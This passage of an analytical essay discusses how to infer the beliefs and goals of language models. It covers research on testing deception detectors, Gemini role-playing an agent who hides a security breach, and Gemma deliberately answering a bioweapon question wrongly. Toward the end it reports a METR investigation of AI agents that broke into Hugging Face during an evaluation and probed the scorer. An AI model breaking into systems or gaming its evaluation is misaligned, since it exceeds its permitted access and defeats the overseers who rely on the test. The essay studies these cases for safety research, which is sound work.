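Smith and colleagues explain why it is harder to attribute beliefs and desires to language models than to animals. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Biologists usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, such as food, safety or a mate, so they can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, so we have to infer both from the same action.

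Smith and colleagues want to test deception detectors, which are methods for telling when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. To do that, they need examples of deception that they can label with confidence. But a single false statement fits several combinations of belief and desire:

| What the model believes | What it wants | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are missing | To mislead the listener | "The documents are secure" |
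| The documents are secure | To be honest | "The documents are secure" |
| This is a story in which the documents are missing | To write its character well | "The documents are secure" |

In the test behind this example, the prompt cast the model as a secret service agent who knew of a security breach, and the president asked about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and racing pulse, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety or machine learning researcher. That supports the third row, though the question itself may have prompted that guess.

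In another case, a user said that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help them build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, as it would if it were trying to deceive the user, but it often went on to explain that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a competent deceiver wouldn't do. Smith and colleagues think it was probably combining a refusal with the instruction to answer in one letter, but say it may instead have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to conceal it.

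Shortness is a poor basis for choosing between such explanations. The shortest description of one false reply may be "it wants to mislead" or "it gives wrong answers to dangerous questions", and the second mentions no belief or aim. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation instead. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors, but if it changes tactics, it may be responding to what the owner thinks.

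For a language model, even this is difficult, because changing the prompt can change what the model believes or what game it thinks it is playing. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

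They are more hopeful about models that act as well as talk. If someone says a safe is empty and then goes to open it, their action is evidence against what they said. A chatbot that only talks can contradict itself, but nothing shows which of the two statements is sincere.

### Network, character or conversation

Gemini's replies as a secret service agent also leave it unclear whether the goal belongs to the character, who wants to hide the breach, or to the network, which produces the character. The fitted goal depends on which replies are in the record.

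Mazeika and colleagues asked one network, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as various American politicians and fitted separate utilities to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. Each character has fairly definite preferences, but a single ranking for the network would describe some of them badly.

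To see how this affects description length, suppose a network plays two characters with opposite preferences. Each character makes 100 choices between two options and goes against its preference in five of them. As before, naming a goal takes 10 bits. Let the rule "use the goal that belongs to the character in the prompt" take another 10.

| Record | Description | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One character, 100 choices | That character's goal | 43 |
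| Both characters, 200 choices | One character's goal for everything | 213 |
| Both characters, 200 choices | Each character's goal, depending on the prompt | 92 |

A single goal describes one character's replies very well. For the network's replies as a whole, the same goal is a worse description than the 200-bit record, and the best description is a conditional rule that the network gives whatever reply suits the character it is playing. This rule is close to Frankish's chat game. It also resembles the perfect actor, except that nothing here requires the network to want to act.

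In a single conversation, the goal may take almost no extra information to describe. If the prompt is an instruction to build the tallest tower, anyone who can see the prompt already knows the goal, and the description only has to add that the model follows instructions. A record of the conversation shows how well the model follows instructions but gives little evidence of what it would pursue without them.

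Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, which they attribute to overlapping training text. An observer who had one model's ranking could therefore describe another's in far fewer bits. Part of what the ranking compresses may be the shared training text rather than anything particular to either model.

This makes the constitutive claim awkward to apply to language models. A defender can say that characters and networks are different systems, each with the goals that best compress its own behaviour. That view is consistent, and it explains why people naturally talk about what a character wants. But anyone deciding whether to trust a model in a new job needs to know how it behaves when the character changes. Smith and colleagues found that telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters in these tests. A goal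 that had predicted everything the character said would then have failed to predict Gemini's next reply.

### Which goal the Hugging Face agents had

Investigators of real incidents also have to choose which goal to attribute to an AI system. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of AI agents that, during an evaluation, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

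Breaking in would serve both an agent looking for answers and an agent interested in the scorer, so investigators have to look for acts on which the two goals differ. Suppose the first agent would open an answer file it found 90% of the time, and the second only 30% of the time. Leaving the file closed would then be $\log_2(0.7/0.1)$, or about 2.8 bits, of evidence for interest in the scorer. Several independent observations of this kind could settle which goal the agents have, but agents that run on the same model or exchange messages may all do the same thing for one shared reason.

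Agents' written reasoning can also distinguish the two goals. Smith and colleagues consider this evidence sound for current models when a model plainly states its intention, but warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action. They also warn that behaviour outside designed tests tends to have more possible explanations, because nobody has controlled the circumstances.

A judgement like METR's may not settle whether the agent had a further goal. An agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score, which would also give it a reason to steal answers. "Get a high score" could then predict the break-in, the interest in the scorer and any theft, while "understand the scorer" would better predict which files the agent read. The narrower goal is more useful for reconstructing what happened, but the broader one may matter more for preventing another incident, since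 an agent that wanted a high score could steal the answers if it lost access to the scorer.
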